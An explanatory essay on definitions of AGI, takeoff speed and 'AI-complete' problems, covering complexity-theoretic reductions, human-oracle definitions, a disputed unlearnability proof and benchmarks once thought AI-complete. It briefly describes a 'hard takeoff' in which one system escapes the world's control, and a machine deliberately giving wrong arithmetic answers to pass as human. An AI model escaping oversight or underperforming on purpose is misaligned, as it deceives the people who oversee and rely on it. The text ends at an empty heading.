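# The minimal conditions for AI takeoff, and what "AI-complete" means

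## Background: general AI, human-level AI and takeoff

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the common name for an AI system that can do most of the mental work people can do. Many writers use "human-level AI" for much the same thing. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a survey of the forecasting literature for the RAND Corporation, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found that forecasters use several thresholds, although both terms suggest a single one. Some forecasters mean a system that does most economically valuable work. Others mean one that matches a typical worker in most professions, one that beats the best experts at nearly everything, or one that automates the research behind better AI. Because these definitions differ, two people can agree on every fact about a system and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

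The choice of threshold matters most in arguments about takeoff, a period in which AI capability grows much faster than before. A common argument is that once machines match people, they can do AI research, which then speeds up progress. Whether this conclusion follows depends on what "match people" means. Researchers coined a related term, "AI-complete", for problems as hard as AI as a whole, borrowing the suffix from a branch of mathematics where "complete" has an exact definition.

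### Three thresholds

A system is general if it can learn and solve problems across many domains, including domains for which nobody prepared it. For example, a program is general in this sense if, with practice, it becomes competent at playing a newly invented board game, analyzing tide records from an unfamiliar coast, and operating a machine it has never used. This definition emphasizes learning, but not all definitions of AGI do. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) sorts published definitions partly by whether they require a system that can learn tasks or one that can do them without first learning them.

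Human equivalence means matching people's performance on a stated range of tasks. For example, *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, compares AI systems with well-educated adults across ten cognitive domains, including reasoning, memory and perception. The researchers took these domains from a standard psychological theory of human abilities and tested AI systems on them using adapted human test batteries. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 57%. Long-term memory was among the weakest areas.

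The term "human-level AI" doesn't specify which tasks the AI must perform or which people it is compared with, and a definition needs both. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) points out that people differ in upbringing, schooling and access to tools, so "performs at the level of a human" has no fixed reference point. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) observes that whoever claims success also picks the tasks, and can widen or narrow the set afterwards.

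The third threshold concerns how AI systems affect the pace of AI research. Suppose a laboratory keeps its staff and chips fixed while its AI systems continue to improve the training methods. The computing power needed to train a system to a given capability falls by half in the first year, by two thirds in the second and by four fifths in the third. The AI systems alone are making progress accelerate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls this self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that AI systems suffice to accelerate progress with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. If the requirement had halved every year, progress would have been exponential but not accelerating.

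Cunningham and colleagues distinguish takeoff from the point at which AI can do AI research as well as people can and at the same cost. In their models, even full automation can fail to produce takeoff if each improvement is harder to find than the last or if some scarce input holds the research back. I. J. Good, by contrast, thought in 1965 that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow from a machine able to design better machines. The older phrase "recursive self-improvement" doesn't make the distinction clear. *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), a note by two of the same economists for METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, lists three meanings: any feedback from AI to better AI, feedback strong enough for faster-than-exponential growth, or improvement with no people involved. The economists stopped using the phrase as a technical term because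 of this ambiguity.

Generality and human equivalence can also come apart from each other, and two imagined systems show how.

The first is a giant table, which Aaronson (2011) uses for another purpose in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*. People decide whether they are talking to a person after a short exchange, so some finite number of bits (Aaronson generously allows 10<sup>20</sup>) covers any realistic conversation. The table lists every possible conversation up to that length and, next to each, what a certain person would type next. A machine that only looked up entries would match that person in conversation. The table would not fit in the observable universe, but it is finite, so it is logically possible. On the stated range, typed conversation of bounded length, the machine is human-equivalent. It is not general, because it has only prepared answers and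 cannot handle a case that the table leaves out. A similar system that could be built is a program trained on 200 office tasks until it equalled the average clerk at each, but which failed at a 201st.

The second system is general, but it learns slowly and performs worse than qualified adults on every professional task. It can learn any language, game or trade its makers give it without special preparation. However, it needs ten years where a person needs one, and it never gets better than a mediocre apprentice.

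The gap between the two thresholds narrows as the range of tasks grows. If the range includes everything that people can learn to do, a system that matches people on it also has whatever generality people have. How general people are is disputed. Goldfeder and colleagues think people have little generality, because they adapt very well to the kinds of task that mattered in their evolution but poorly to others, and the best human chess player loses to programs that are not especially hard to write. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have replied that the brain is general in the way a computer is, able to learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues doubt this, and add that it would not help much even if it were true, because no one has unlimited time or memory, and within real limits a person can handle only a tiny fraction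 of possible problems. The two sides are partly answering different questions. Hassabis and Musk are describing what a brain could learn without limits, while Goldfeder and colleagues are describing what it does learn within them, which is the useful question for comparing actual systems.

### What takeoff measures

Generality and human equivalence describe what a system can do at a given moment, whereas takeoff describes how fast capability grows. A system could therefore be general and human-equivalent without causing takeoff. It might, for example, cost so much to run that no laboratory could use it for research, and progress would go on as before. Inferring takeoff requires a further premise about how the system affects AI research, and the third threshold concerns that effect. Even self-sustaining acceleration is not quite the same as takeoff, because it could be mild or short-lived,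 and because capability could also surge without any help from the AI if investors paid for far more chips.

Takeoff speed is also separate from when advanced AI will arrive (timelines) and from continuity. *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter on the subject, treats speed as how quickly capabilities improve and continuity as how smoothly and predictably they improve, so a very fast takeoff can still follow a smooth curve.

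Researchers have measured the speed of takeoff in several ways that are not equivalent. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* catalogues these measures, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom's, which is the calendar time between a system reaching roughly human level and its intelligence vastly exceeding that of all humanity combined. He calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days.

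Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, defines takeoff speed by economic growth instead. In a slow takeoff, world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. In a fast takeoff, output doubles within a year without an earlier four-year doubling. "Slow" is relative, since doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, while an economy growing at 3% a year takes more than 23 years to double. His definition also allows for no takeoff, if output never doubles within a year.

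The two definitions can classify the same case differently. For example, a company's AI might go from human level to far beyond it in six months inside the laboratory, while the outside economy grows as usual. If the company then releases it and world output doubles within a year, the takeoff is moderate on Bostrom's scale but fast by Christiano's definition. Sarma and colleagues also see that capabilities and economic effects can diverge, so they distinguish the speed at which capabilities improve from diffusion, the speed at which the economy adopts them. Some of the people they survey worry most about fast progress with slow diffusion, because outsiders would see little of the progress until someone decided to deploy the result.

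A third dispute is about how evenly the growth spreads. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, described a "hard takeoff" in which one system quickly outstrips the rest of the world's ability to control it. The economist Robin Hanson rejected this picture because he expected no single project, or small set of projects, to get so far ahead. The catalogue labels his view "slow" but warns that the label can mislead, because Hanson has argued that machine intelligence could make the whole economy double within months.

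Bostrom's measure of takeoff time is hard to apply because it starts when AI becomes "human-level". Tobias Baumann, a researcher quoted in the same catalogue, expects no such moment, because he thinks AI will pass people in some domains long before others. He would track how fast the share of economic activity that comes from autonomous AI systems rises. Tom Davidson's 2023 model of takeoff uses a similar measure. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* reports that he predicted about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. Measures like these replace one threshold with two points on a scale, which makes them easier to apply to a system that is very good at some things and poor at others, though someone must still decide which jobs AI "can do".

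### Completeness in complexity theory

Computational complexity theory is the study of how much time, memory and other resources it takes to solve problems. A "problem" in this field is a family of questions of the same form, such as "can this map be coloured with three colours?", and each particular map is an instance. Theorists measure how the work grows with the size of the instance, n. As Aaronson explains, they call a method efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n², and inefficient if the time grows exponentially, as 2ⁿ does. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the school method takes about n² steps. Checking all 2ⁿ candidate solutions to a problem is infeasible even at n = 1,000.

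A complexity class is a set of problems that share such a bound. Roughly, P contains the problems that an efficient method can solve, and NP contains those for which an efficient method can check a proposed solution. For example, a completed Sudoku grid is easy to check even if it was hard to fill in. Every problem in P is also in NP. Most theorists believe that NP is larger, though nobody has proved it.

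A reduction is an efficient procedure that turns any instance of one problem into an instance of another with the same answer, so that a solver for the second also solves the first. For example, map colouring is the problem of colouring each country red, green or blue so that no two neighbours share a colour. It can be reduced to satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be made true by some choice of true or false for each of its variables.

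Take Belgium, France and Germany, each of which borders the other two. Use nine variables, one for each pairing of country and colour, so that B-red is true when Belgium is red. Then join two sorts of condition with "and":

- Each country has a colour: (B-red or B-green or B-blue), and the same for France and Germany. That makes three conditions.
- Neighbours differ: not both B-red and F-red, and the same for every border and every colour. Three borders and three colours make nine conditions.

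Setting B-red, F-green and G-blue to true and the rest to false satisfies all twelve conditions, and the true variables give the colouring. Adding Luxembourg, which borders all three countries, brings the totals to twelve variables and 22 conditions. No choice of values satisfies all 22, because four countries that all touch one another need four colours. In general, a map with c countries and b borders gives 3c variables and c + 3b conditions, so a program can write the formula quickly even for a large map.

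This reduction shows that satisfiability is at least as hard as map colouring, because a fast solver for formulas could also colour maps quickly. It does not show that map colouring is hard. Colouring a map with two colours also reduces to satisfiability, but it is easy to do directly by colouring one country, giving its neighbours the other colour, and continuing until the map is full or two neighbours clash.

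A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it. In 1971 Stephen Cook proved that satisfiability is hard for NP, even though NP has infinitely many members. His proof uses the fact that every problem in NP has an efficient procedure for checking solutions. Cook showed how to write the steps of any such procedure as a formula with true-or-false variables, so that some choice of values satisfies the formula exactly when some proposed solution would pass the check.

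A problem is complete for a class if it is hard for the class and also belongs to it. Some problems meet only the first condition. For example, every NP problem reduces to the question of whether a given program ever stops running, because we can write a program that searches for a solution and stops when it finds one. No method answers that question in every case, so it is hard for NP but not in NP. Satisfiability is NP-complete because it is NP-hard and also in NP, since anyone can check a proposed choice of values quickly.

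An efficient solver for any one NP-complete problem could be used to solve every problem in NP efficiently, because translating an instance and then running the solver would still take only polynomial time. Reductions also chain together, so after Cook's proof a single reduction from satisfiability was enough to show that another problem was hard for NP. Richard Karp used this in 1972 to prove 21 problems NP-complete. The list is now much longer and includes the general forms of the travelling salesperson problem and Sudoku.

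Showing that a problem is complete requires an exactly defined class of problems and a proved reduction. A reputation for difficulty is not a substitute for either. Nobody has published a fast way for ordinary computers to factor large numbers, yet Aaronson reports strong evidence that factoring is not NP-complete. A fast factoring method would break much of the cryptography used on the internet but, as far as anyone knows, would not provide a fast way to solve the travelling salesperson problem. Anyone who calls a problem "AI-complete" in the strict sense therefore has to say which problems make up AI, and how a solver for this one could be used to solve the others.

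## How "AI-complete" is defined by comparison with people

People used the term "AI-complete" for more than fifteen years before anyone defined it formally. Most accounts credit the researcher Fanya Montalvo with coining it in the 1980s. Erik Mueller used it in his 1987 doctoral thesis on programs that daydream. He called daydreaming another AI-complete problem, meaning that anyone who could solve one AI problem could solve all the others. John Mallery applied the term to foreign policy in a 1988 conference paper.

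In 1991 the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, gained an entry for *AI-complete*. It defines a problem as AI-complete if solving it presupposes solving the "strong AI problem", which means building human-level intelligence. The two examples are building a system that sees as well as a person and one that understands and speaks a language as well as a person. According to the entry, these look like separate problems, but every attempt to solve them had failed because they need so much background knowledge and "intelligence". The 2003 edition has almost the same text, with "so far (1991)" changed to "so far (2003)".

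This definition covers only half of what completeness requires. It makes an AI-complete problem at least as hard as human-level AI, but it doesn't list the problems that make up AI or include any reductions. Yampolskiy, in *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy* (2012), quotes an argument from a 1992 encyclopedia of AI: understanding language takes encyclopedic knowledge, so a complete language system would also be a complete intelligent system. The premise is plausible, since a reader has to know how payment works to tell who "she" is in "Anna paid Maria because she had fixed the roof". But a program could know enough about roofs and payment to understand that sentence and still be unable to plan a roof repair. A reduction would be a procedure for using the language system to produce the plan, and the encyclopedia's argument doesn't include one.

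### Hard because nobody has solved it

*CAPTCHA* (von Ahn, Blum and colleagues, 2003) gave one of the earliest formal definitions. A CAPTCHA is an automated test that most people can pass and current programs can't, such as reading a distorted word. Websites use these tests to keep out programs that open thousands of accounts. Von Ahn and colleagues wanted to base CAPTCHAs on unsolved AI problems, much as cryptographers rely on the difficulty of factoring, so they had to define "unsolved AI problem".

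They define an AI problem as a triple (S, D, f). S is a set of instances, D is a probability distribution over them, and f gives the correct answer to each. For distorted words, S contains the distorted images, D describes how the test picks a word and a distortion, and f maps each image to its word. The rest of the definition has three parts:

- Some fraction of people, α, greater than zero, must be able to answer correctly with probability greater than δ.
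- A program is a (δ, τ) solution if it answers correctly with probability at least δ and takes no longer than time τ on any instance.
- The problem is (δ, τ)-hard if no current program is a (δ, τ) solution and the AI community agrees that one is hard to find.

Suppose that a fifth of all people can read more than 90% of the distorted words, while the best program reads 60% of them in under ten seconds. If δ is 90% and τ is ten seconds, the problem is hard, provided researchers agree. If δ is 50%, it is not hard, because the program already exceeds that threshold.

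Yampolskiy objects that this definition relies on a "democratic consensus" among researchers and ignores the time it takes to solve the problem. He is right about the consensus but only partly right about time. The definition limits the program's running time to τ, but von Ahn and colleagues explicitly put no limit on how long people may take, even if someone would have to live for hundreds of years to finish.

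Von Ahn and colleagues' definition of a CAPTCHA does contain a reduction. A test qualifies only if a procedure can turn any program that passes it too often into a solution to some hard AI problem. This links the test to one AI problem, but it does not link that problem to the rest of AI, so the definition has no notion of completeness. They wrote that they were not trying to capture every problem in AI, and they asked readers not to inspect the definition "with a philosophical eye".

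A problem that is hard in this sense can also stop being hard when someone writes a program that solves it. *Up to the Challenge*, a news article from the period, reports that Greg Mori and Jitendra Malik at Berkeley wrote a program that cracked Gimpy, the distorted-word test on Yahoo's registration page. Gimpy was then no longer hard at the success rate the program reached, even though the images and correct answers hadn't changed. Satisfiability, by contrast, would still be NP-complete if someone found a fast solver for it.

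Von Ahn and colleagues settled for consensus because they saw no way to prove that every program must fail a test that people pass. On a mechanistic view, the human brain is itself a program that passes the test. This is also a problem for the more ambitious definitions.

### A machine that can consult a person

Complexity theorists often study what a machine could do if it had an "oracle", an imaginary component that answers questions of a certain kind in a single step. *Towards a theory of AI completeness* (Shahaf and Amir, 2007) describes a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, with a person as its oracle. According to a University of Illinois page on Amir's project, AI researchers had been splitting hard problems into pieces and solving the pieces in isolation, and Amir wanted a theory that related the fundamental problems to one another.

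In this model, the work needed to solve a problem is expressed as a pair, ⟨human part, machine part⟩. Each part describes how that work grows with the problem's size, n. O(n) means the work grows at most in proportion to n, and O(n²) means it grows at most in proportion to n².

One of the problems they classified is the Turing test, in which a machine holds a typed conversation and tries to pass for a person. Suppose that the judge asks n questions, each of limited length, and the machine forwards them to its human helper. The cost depends on what the helper is like:

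- If the helper remembers the conversation, the machine forwards each question once and the helper answers it. The cost is ⟨O(n), O(n)⟩.
- If the helper remembers nothing, the machine has to resend the whole conversation every time. For question number k it sends k questions and the k − 1 earlier replies, which makes 2k − 1 messages. The total is 1 + 3 + 5 + … + (2n − 1) = n², so ten questions take 100 messages instead of 10. If the helper can take in any message in one step, the cost is ⟨O(n), O(n²)⟩.
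- If the helper remembers nothing and also needs time to read in proportion to the length of the text, the human part grows as well, and the cost is ⟨O(n²), O(n²)⟩.

The classification depends on assumptions about the person. Shahaf and Amir allowed for several kinds of person, and Yampolskiy lists four: one who answers any question in constant time, one whose time depends on the length of the question, one who is right only with a certain probability, and one who does better when paid.

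The same problem can also be solved with different mixes of human and computer work. For image classification, Shahaf and Amir give one method in which the person does all the classifying and another that relies on the person less. Which method is better depends on how much an hour of a person's time is worth compared with an hour of computing.

This model is closer to complexity theory than the CAPTCHA definition. It measures the work needed to solve a problem and defines reductions between problems, so researchers can ask whether two AI problems are equally hard. For example, Shahaf and Amir reduce understanding written language to understanding speech by running the text through text-to-speech software. But the model doesn't specify which questions the person can answer, so it lacks the fixed class of problems needed to define completeness.

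The human part of the pair is also hard to interpret. In the Turing test example, the machine only carries messages, and the pair counts only how often the machine needs human help. If someone wrote a program that could answer the questions, the human part would drop to zero. If the brain is a program, as von Ahn and colleagues suggest, the human part is in principle zero for every problem, although the machine part might be enormous. The pairs would then describe the methods people currently know rather than how hard the problems are.

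### Yampolskiy's definitions and the Turing test

Yampolskiy tried to copy the structure of NP-completeness exactly. His human oracle is a function that takes in a string of text or data and returns another string. He offers two versions. *HumanBest* is a union of all human minds, so it can do anything that any person can do. *HumanAverage* returns the average decision of all human minds. A problem is an "AI problem" if the human oracle can solve it. He then gives three definitions:

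- A problem is AI-complete if it is an AI problem and every AI problem can be converted into it in polynomial time.
- A problem is AI-hard if some AI-complete problem reduces to it. It doesn't have to be an AI problem itself.
- A problem is AI-easy if a program could solve it in polynomial time with the help of a solver for some AI problem.

He uses a Turing reduction, which is looser than the kind of reduction in the map-colouring example. The program may call the solver several times, whereas the earlier kind translates one instance into one other instance.

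As Cook did with satisfiability, Yampolskiy needed a first complete problem, and he chose the Turing test. His argument goes as follows:

1. The test requires human-like answers. The human oracle gives human-like answers by definition, so it can pass, and the Turing test is an AI problem.
2. Take any other AI problem. For each input x, the human oracle returns some output y.
3. Put x to the machine as a question in a Turing test. Copying out x is quick, so the conversion takes polynomial time.
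4. A machine that can pass the test will reply with y. So a solver for the Turing test also solves the other problem.

Once he has shown that one problem is AI-complete, he can use shorter arguments for others. He reduces the Turing test to question answering by turning each of the judge's remarks into a question for a question-answering system and using its answer as the reply. He notes that this works only if the questions can include earlier parts of the conversation. He then reduces question answering to speech understanding with text-to-speech software, as Shahaf and Amir did for written language. Since people can answer questions and understand speech, he concludes that both problems are AI-complete.

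The speech reduction depends on how "speech understanding" is defined. Text-to-speech software can turn a written question into a spoken one, but a system that transcribed speech perfectly would only turn it back into writing. The reduction works only if "speech understanding" includes answering any spoken question as a person would, which makes question answering part of the problem by definition.

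Yampolskiy uses the same approach to rule out chess as AI-complete. A starting position on a standard board can hold only a limited amount of information, so it can't encode every question that a judge might ask. The same limit applies to a Turing test of fixed length, which is why the giant table of conversations could be finite. So the argument distinguishes the Turing test from chess only if the conversation can be as long as the judge likes.

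His example of an AI-hard problem is programming, which he defines as turning a description in ordinary language into a program that meets every stated and unstated requirement. The Turing test reduces to programming, because one can turn any remark by the judge into an assignment to write a program that responds as an average person would. But programming is not an AI problem by his definition, because it includes assignments that no person is known to be able to complete, such as "Write a program to pass Turing Test".

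Problems that no person can solve can therefore be AI-hard but never AI-complete. Yampolskiy excludes programming from the AI-complete class using the example of a request to build an AI. This matters for takeoff because a system that solved an AI-complete problem would match people at what they can already do, but the definition doesn't imply that it could design its own successor.

### Which person is the oracle?

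The argument about the Turing test fails at step 4, because the machine that passes need not imitate a person with all the abilities of the oracle that defines the class. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2018) explicitly defines AI problems as those that the union of all humans can solve. These include translating Basque, diagnosing rare skin diseases and proving theorems in algebraic geometry, since somebody can do each of them. Hardly anybody can do all three, so a machine can pass the Turing test while imitating someone who can do none of them. If the judge asks for a proof, the machine can reply that it is bad at maths, which is a plausible human answer but doesn't solve the problem.

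One could instead require the machine to answer as HumanBest would. The reduction then works, but only because the test now consists of every question that anyone can answer. It also no longer tests whether the machine can pass for a person, because no person speaks every language and practises every profession.

Using HumanAverage doesn't solve the problem either. Most people don't know Basque, so the average answer to a question about a Basque sentence is a bad guess. Defining AI problems as those HumanAverage could solve would leave out most of what specialists do. Yampolskiy mixes the two standards, because he defines the class by the union of all minds, but the programming assignment requires a reply like an average person's.

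Arithmetic makes the mismatch worse. Trazzi and Yampolskiy recall Turing's observation that a machine would have to make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, because otherwise its accuracy would reveal that it was a machine. If we use a machine that passes the Turing test to multiply numbers, it will therefore sometimes give a wrong answer on purpose. Trazzi and Yampolskiy write in one place that solving the Turing test would let us solve "most" problems of interest in AI, and in another that all AI problems reduce to it, which is what completeness requires.

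The oracle's answers are not always well defined either. If two radiologists read the same scan differently, the union of their minds contains both readings, and HumanBest needs a further rule to choose between them. Yampolskiy recognises that many AI problems have no single correct answer, and he suggests combining people's answers as "wisdom of crowds" studies do. Someone would then have to specify how to combine them for each kind of problem, since an average makes sense for estimates of a person's weight but not for translations of a poem. Von Ahn and colleagues avoid the difficulty by including the correct answer, f, in the definition of the problem, so their definition covers only problems for which somebody can say what the correct answer is.

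The person's tools also matter. Multiplying two 40-digit numbers by the school method takes about 1,600 steps, which is tedious with pencil and paper and close to impossible without them. Aaronson notes that in principle a person could work through any efficient algorithm on paper, but he doubts that we should think of people as able to solve even every problem in P efficiently. He leaves open what the "unaided" human intellect can compute. Yampolskiy lets the oracle use a computer only to put data into a form people can take in, such as by playing a video file, because with more help the class would include everything computers can do. He doesn't give a rule for pencil and paper. If the person has unlimited paper and, as in von Ahn's definition, unlimited time, the class includes every problem that any computer could solve.

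The class also changes as people's abilities change. Before the 1820s nobody alive could read Egyptian hieroglyphs, so HumanBest could not translate them. Once Champollion had deciphered them, HumanBest could, and translating hieroglyphs became an AI problem though the inscriptions had not changed. When the last speaker of an unrecorded language dies, translating that language leaves the class. NP, by contrast, contains the same problems today as in 1971. One could try to avoid these changes by expanding Yampolskiy's class to include everything people could learn to do, but nobody knows how to list those problems, and the questions about time and paper would remain.

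Yampolskiy accepts that his definitions depend on the agent used as the reference, and that humans are one choice among several. He proposes the terms "Animal-Complete" and "Computer-Complete" for classes defined in the same way by what animals and computers can do.

### Why polynomial-time reductions don't help

Suppose the oracle were one particular person with a fixed set of tools and a clear answer to every question. Polynomial-time reductions would still cause a problem if an efficient program could simulate that person, even if no one had written that program.

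For example, the problem of understanding speech, stated as yes-or-no questions about recordings, can be reduced to the problem of deciding whether a number is even. The reduction runs the program that simulates the person, with the recording as input, and outputs 2 if the answer is yes and 3 if it is no. The output is even exactly when the answer is yes. The procedure takes polynomial time, so it is a valid reduction. The same method works for every yes-or-no question that the person can answer, so deciding whether a number is even would be AI-complete.

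A reduction between two problems is informative only if the procedure that carries it out is too weak to solve those problems by itself. Most theorists believe that polynomial-time procedures can't solve NP-complete problems, so polynomial-time reductions appear to be informative for NP. But if people can be simulated in polynomial time, those procedures can do everything that people can, and the definition of "AI-complete" no longer distinguishes hard AI problems from easy ones.

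No one knows whether such a program exists, but many people who work on AI would expect it to. The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij has defended the "tractable cognition thesis", that human thinking uses only computations that finish in a feasible amount of time. Anyone who accepts this thesis and wants a useful notion of AI-completeness needs a weaker kind of reduction, like those theorists use to compare problems within the class P, and Yampolskiy's definitions don't include one.

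Kristina Šekrst raised a related doubt in a 2020 book chapter on AI-completeness. In her view, an efficient solution to an AI-complete problem would not necessarily solve the problem of strong AI. Her claim would be false if AI-complete problems were "complete" in the strict sense, which requires reductions that let a solution to one problem solve all the others. Nobody has given such reductions for most of the problems called AI-complete. Yampolskiy lists more than a dozen candidates that he says have not yet been shown to be AI-complete, including machine translation, dreaming and working out which sense of a word a sentence uses.

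Her doubt would remain even if all the reductions existed, because they would show only that a solver for one problem matches people on the other problems in the class. A system can have this human equivalence without being general, as the giant table does. A proof of AI-completeness based on a human oracle would therefore establish generality only if the class included the ability to learn new things, and neither Yampolskiy nor Shahaf and Amir state that as a requirement.

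### Is human-like behaviour too hard to learn?

The definitions above concern how hard it is to do what people do, not how hard it is to find a program that does it. Programmers now build most AI systems by machine learning, in which an algorithm searches for a program that fits a large collection of examples. In 2024 van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, including the complexity theorist Antonina Kolokolova, published what they called a proof that this search is intractable for human-like behaviour. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* concluded that any AI system built in the near future would be at best a "decoy", and that claims of inevitable AGI were false.

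AI-by-Learning is the task of a hypothetical engineer who can collect as many examples as she likes of situations and of what people do in them. Her data contain no errors or bias, she can use any learning method, present or future, and a program that would meet her goal is guaranteed to exist.

Each situation s is a string of n bits. B is the set of all possible behaviours and B<sub>s</sub> is the smaller set of behaviours that a person might show in situation s. Choosing at random from B gives a human-like behaviour with probability |B<sub>s</sub>|/|B|. The engineer has to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, for which

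Pr[A(s) ∈ B<sub>s</sub>] ≥ |B<sub>s</sub>|/|B| + ε(n).

The program has to do better than chance by at least ε(n), and the engineer only has to succeed with probability δ(n). Both quantities can be very small, as long as they don't shrink faster than one divided by some polynomial in n. For example, suppose that people might do any of 4 things out of 16, so a program choosing at random would pick a human-like behaviour 25% of the time. With n = 100 and ε(n) = 1/n², a program that picked one 25.01% of the time would be good enough.

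To show that even this is too hard, van Rooij and colleagues use a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. One receives samples of n-bit strings, each with a label of 0 or 1, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either some efficient program of size at most k labels every string correctly, or no program of that size does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The problem is to say which. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that it is NP-hard, so most theorists believe that no efficient method can solve it. The proof then runs as follows:

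1. Suppose that an efficient method for AI-by-Learning exists.
2. Take any instance of Perfect-vs-Chance and give its samples to the method, treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours.
3. Test the resulting program on fresh samples.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times and keep the program that does best.
5. If this program clearly beats chance, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise answer that none beats chance.

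Step 4 repeats the method because its success rate is low. If it succeeds once in every 100 attempts, the probability that it fails 1,000 times in a row is about 1 in 23,000. So if a perfect program exists, the method will almost certainly find a program that beats chance, and if no program beats chance, it can't find one. The procedure therefore solves Perfect-vs-Chance efficiently, which contradicts Hirahara's result, so the method supposed in step 1 can't exist.

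Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, replied that the proof never characterises the distribution of human behaviour. If he is right, step 2 fails. The method in step 1 learns from examples of what people do, but the samples in step 2 can come from any distribution that a computer can sample from efficiently. A method could therefore fail on those samples and still work well on human behaviour.

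The theorem can be read in two ways, and neither supports the conclusion. If the method must learn from any distribution, the proof works. Guerzhoy notes that the paper's appendix requires the method to work "regardless of the distribution". But the theorem then shows only that some efficient programs can't be learned from examples, which Leslie Valiant and others have known since the 1980s. If the method only needs to learn from human behaviour, the theorem would be important, but nobody has reduced Perfect-vs-Chance to that problem.

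Guerzhoy also shows that the argument would rule out things programs can already do. It uses no facts about people, so one could replace "human behaviour" with "labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a well-known image collection, and conclude that no program can learn to label them. Programs learned to do so in 2012. He also applies the argument to sorting images by whether their average brightness is above or below the midpoint of the scale, which is easy to learn. A general problem can be hard even though particular kinds of instance are easy. Satisfiability, for example, is NP-complete, but it is easy when every condition involves only two variables.

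Van Rooij and colleagues themselves call Perfect-vs-Chance a somewhat unnatural problem with no special connection to human cognition, which supports Guerzhoy's objection. They also argue that the real task must be harder than theirs, since they gave the engineer perfect data and set such a low bar. But as Guerzhoy points out, they may have made their task much harder by requiring a method that works on every distribution, so their result is not a lower limit on the difficulty of learning from people.

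The proof could perhaps be repaired by showing that some human behaviour is unlearnable. People can follow instructions, so arguably they can carry out any algorithm, including cryptographic ones designed to be impossible to work out from their results. Guerzhoy replies that people have limited working memory and would need pen and paper for such algorithms. Learning might become easy if the examples included the written steps. Without them, it might be impossible for an uninteresting reason, as when the learner never sees the secret random key used to encrypt a message.

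A repaired proof would also have to consider that some learning methods suit some kinds of data. Guerzhoy's example is the convolutional network, whose structure helps it learn from natural images, although no method is best on every possible problem. Some method might suit human behaviour in the same way. Guerzhoy doesn't claim that one exists, and he says he has not proved that human-like behaviour can be learned. Settling the question with this kind of proof would first require a precise mathematical description of human behaviour, which Yampolskiy's human oracle would also need.

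## What became of the problems once called AI-complete

If a problem were AI-complete in the strict sense, a program that solved it would let us solve all the other AI-complete problems with little extra work. Programs have reached human scores on several problems that people called AI-complete, which provides a rough test of this claim. In four of the five cases below, the first program to match people could do very little else. The exception is the Turing test, which a general-purpose language model passed. Defenders of AI-completeness can reply that reaching a human score on a test is not the same as solving the problem, and in most of these cases they are right.

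### Translation and object recognition

In 1960 the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel argued that good translation needs knowledge of the world. His example was the sentence "The box was in the pen," from a story about a boy who loses his toy box. Many languages have different words for a playpen and a writing pen, and grammar doesn't help a translator choose between them. The translator has to know how big toy boxes and pens are. Since the next sentence might depend on medicine or table manners, a good translator seemed to need most of what an educated adult knows.

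In 2018 Microsoft researchers reported that bilingual raters scored their neural network's Chinese-to-English news translations about as highly as professional ones. The network was trained on millions of sentences paired with their translations. The raters scored one sentence at a time, so they could miss mistakes such as translating the same name differently in different sentences. Later that year Läubli, Sennrich and Volk showed the same translations to professional translators, who preferred the human versions more strongly when they read whole articles. The network could only translate, so it couldn't answer a question about an article it had just put into English.

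The Jargon File's entry for *AI-complete* gave vision as an example, because seeing requires so much context. A grey lump is probably a computer mouse if it's on a desk and a stone if it's on a beach. The best-known test of computer vision was the ImageNet contest, in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories and had five guesses at each. In 2012 a convolutional network from the University of Toronto got about 15% of the photographs wrong, against 26% for the next-best entry. By 2015 a Microsoft network was below 5%, slightly better than the usual figure for human error, 5.1%. That figure is the score of one researcher, Andrej Karpathy, who practised on the categories (many of them dog breeds) and then labelled 1,500 photographs.

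The networks gave each photograph labels from a fixed list. They couldn't locate a dog in the picture or predict what it was about to do. They were also less reliable than their test scores suggested. In 2019 researchers at MIT and IBM photographed household objects tipped over, at odd angles and in cluttered rooms, and the accuracy of leading networks fell by more than 40 percentage points on these pictures.

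### CAPTCHAs

Of the five problems, CAPTCHAs had the weakest claim to being AI-complete. *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence* notes that people often call them "reverse Turing tests", because a machine does the judging, but von Ahn and colleagues tied each test to only one hard AI problem. They argued that a test was useful whether or not anyone broke it, because it would either keep programs out or lead to a solution to that problem. Reading distorted words seemed to need human perception because people separate letters that touch and guess the smudged ones from the rest of the word.

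In 2014 Google researchers reported that a network they had built to read house numbers in street photographs could solve the hardest category of Google's own distorted-text puzzles 99.8% of the time. The skill transferred, but both problems consist of reading characters from a messy image. Websites were already moving to a different kind of puzzle, in which people pick out the photographs that contain, say, traffic lights. In 2024 researchers at ETH Zurich reported that they could solve all of these too, using a different network, an object detector they had retrained on labelled photographs.

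### Winograd schemas

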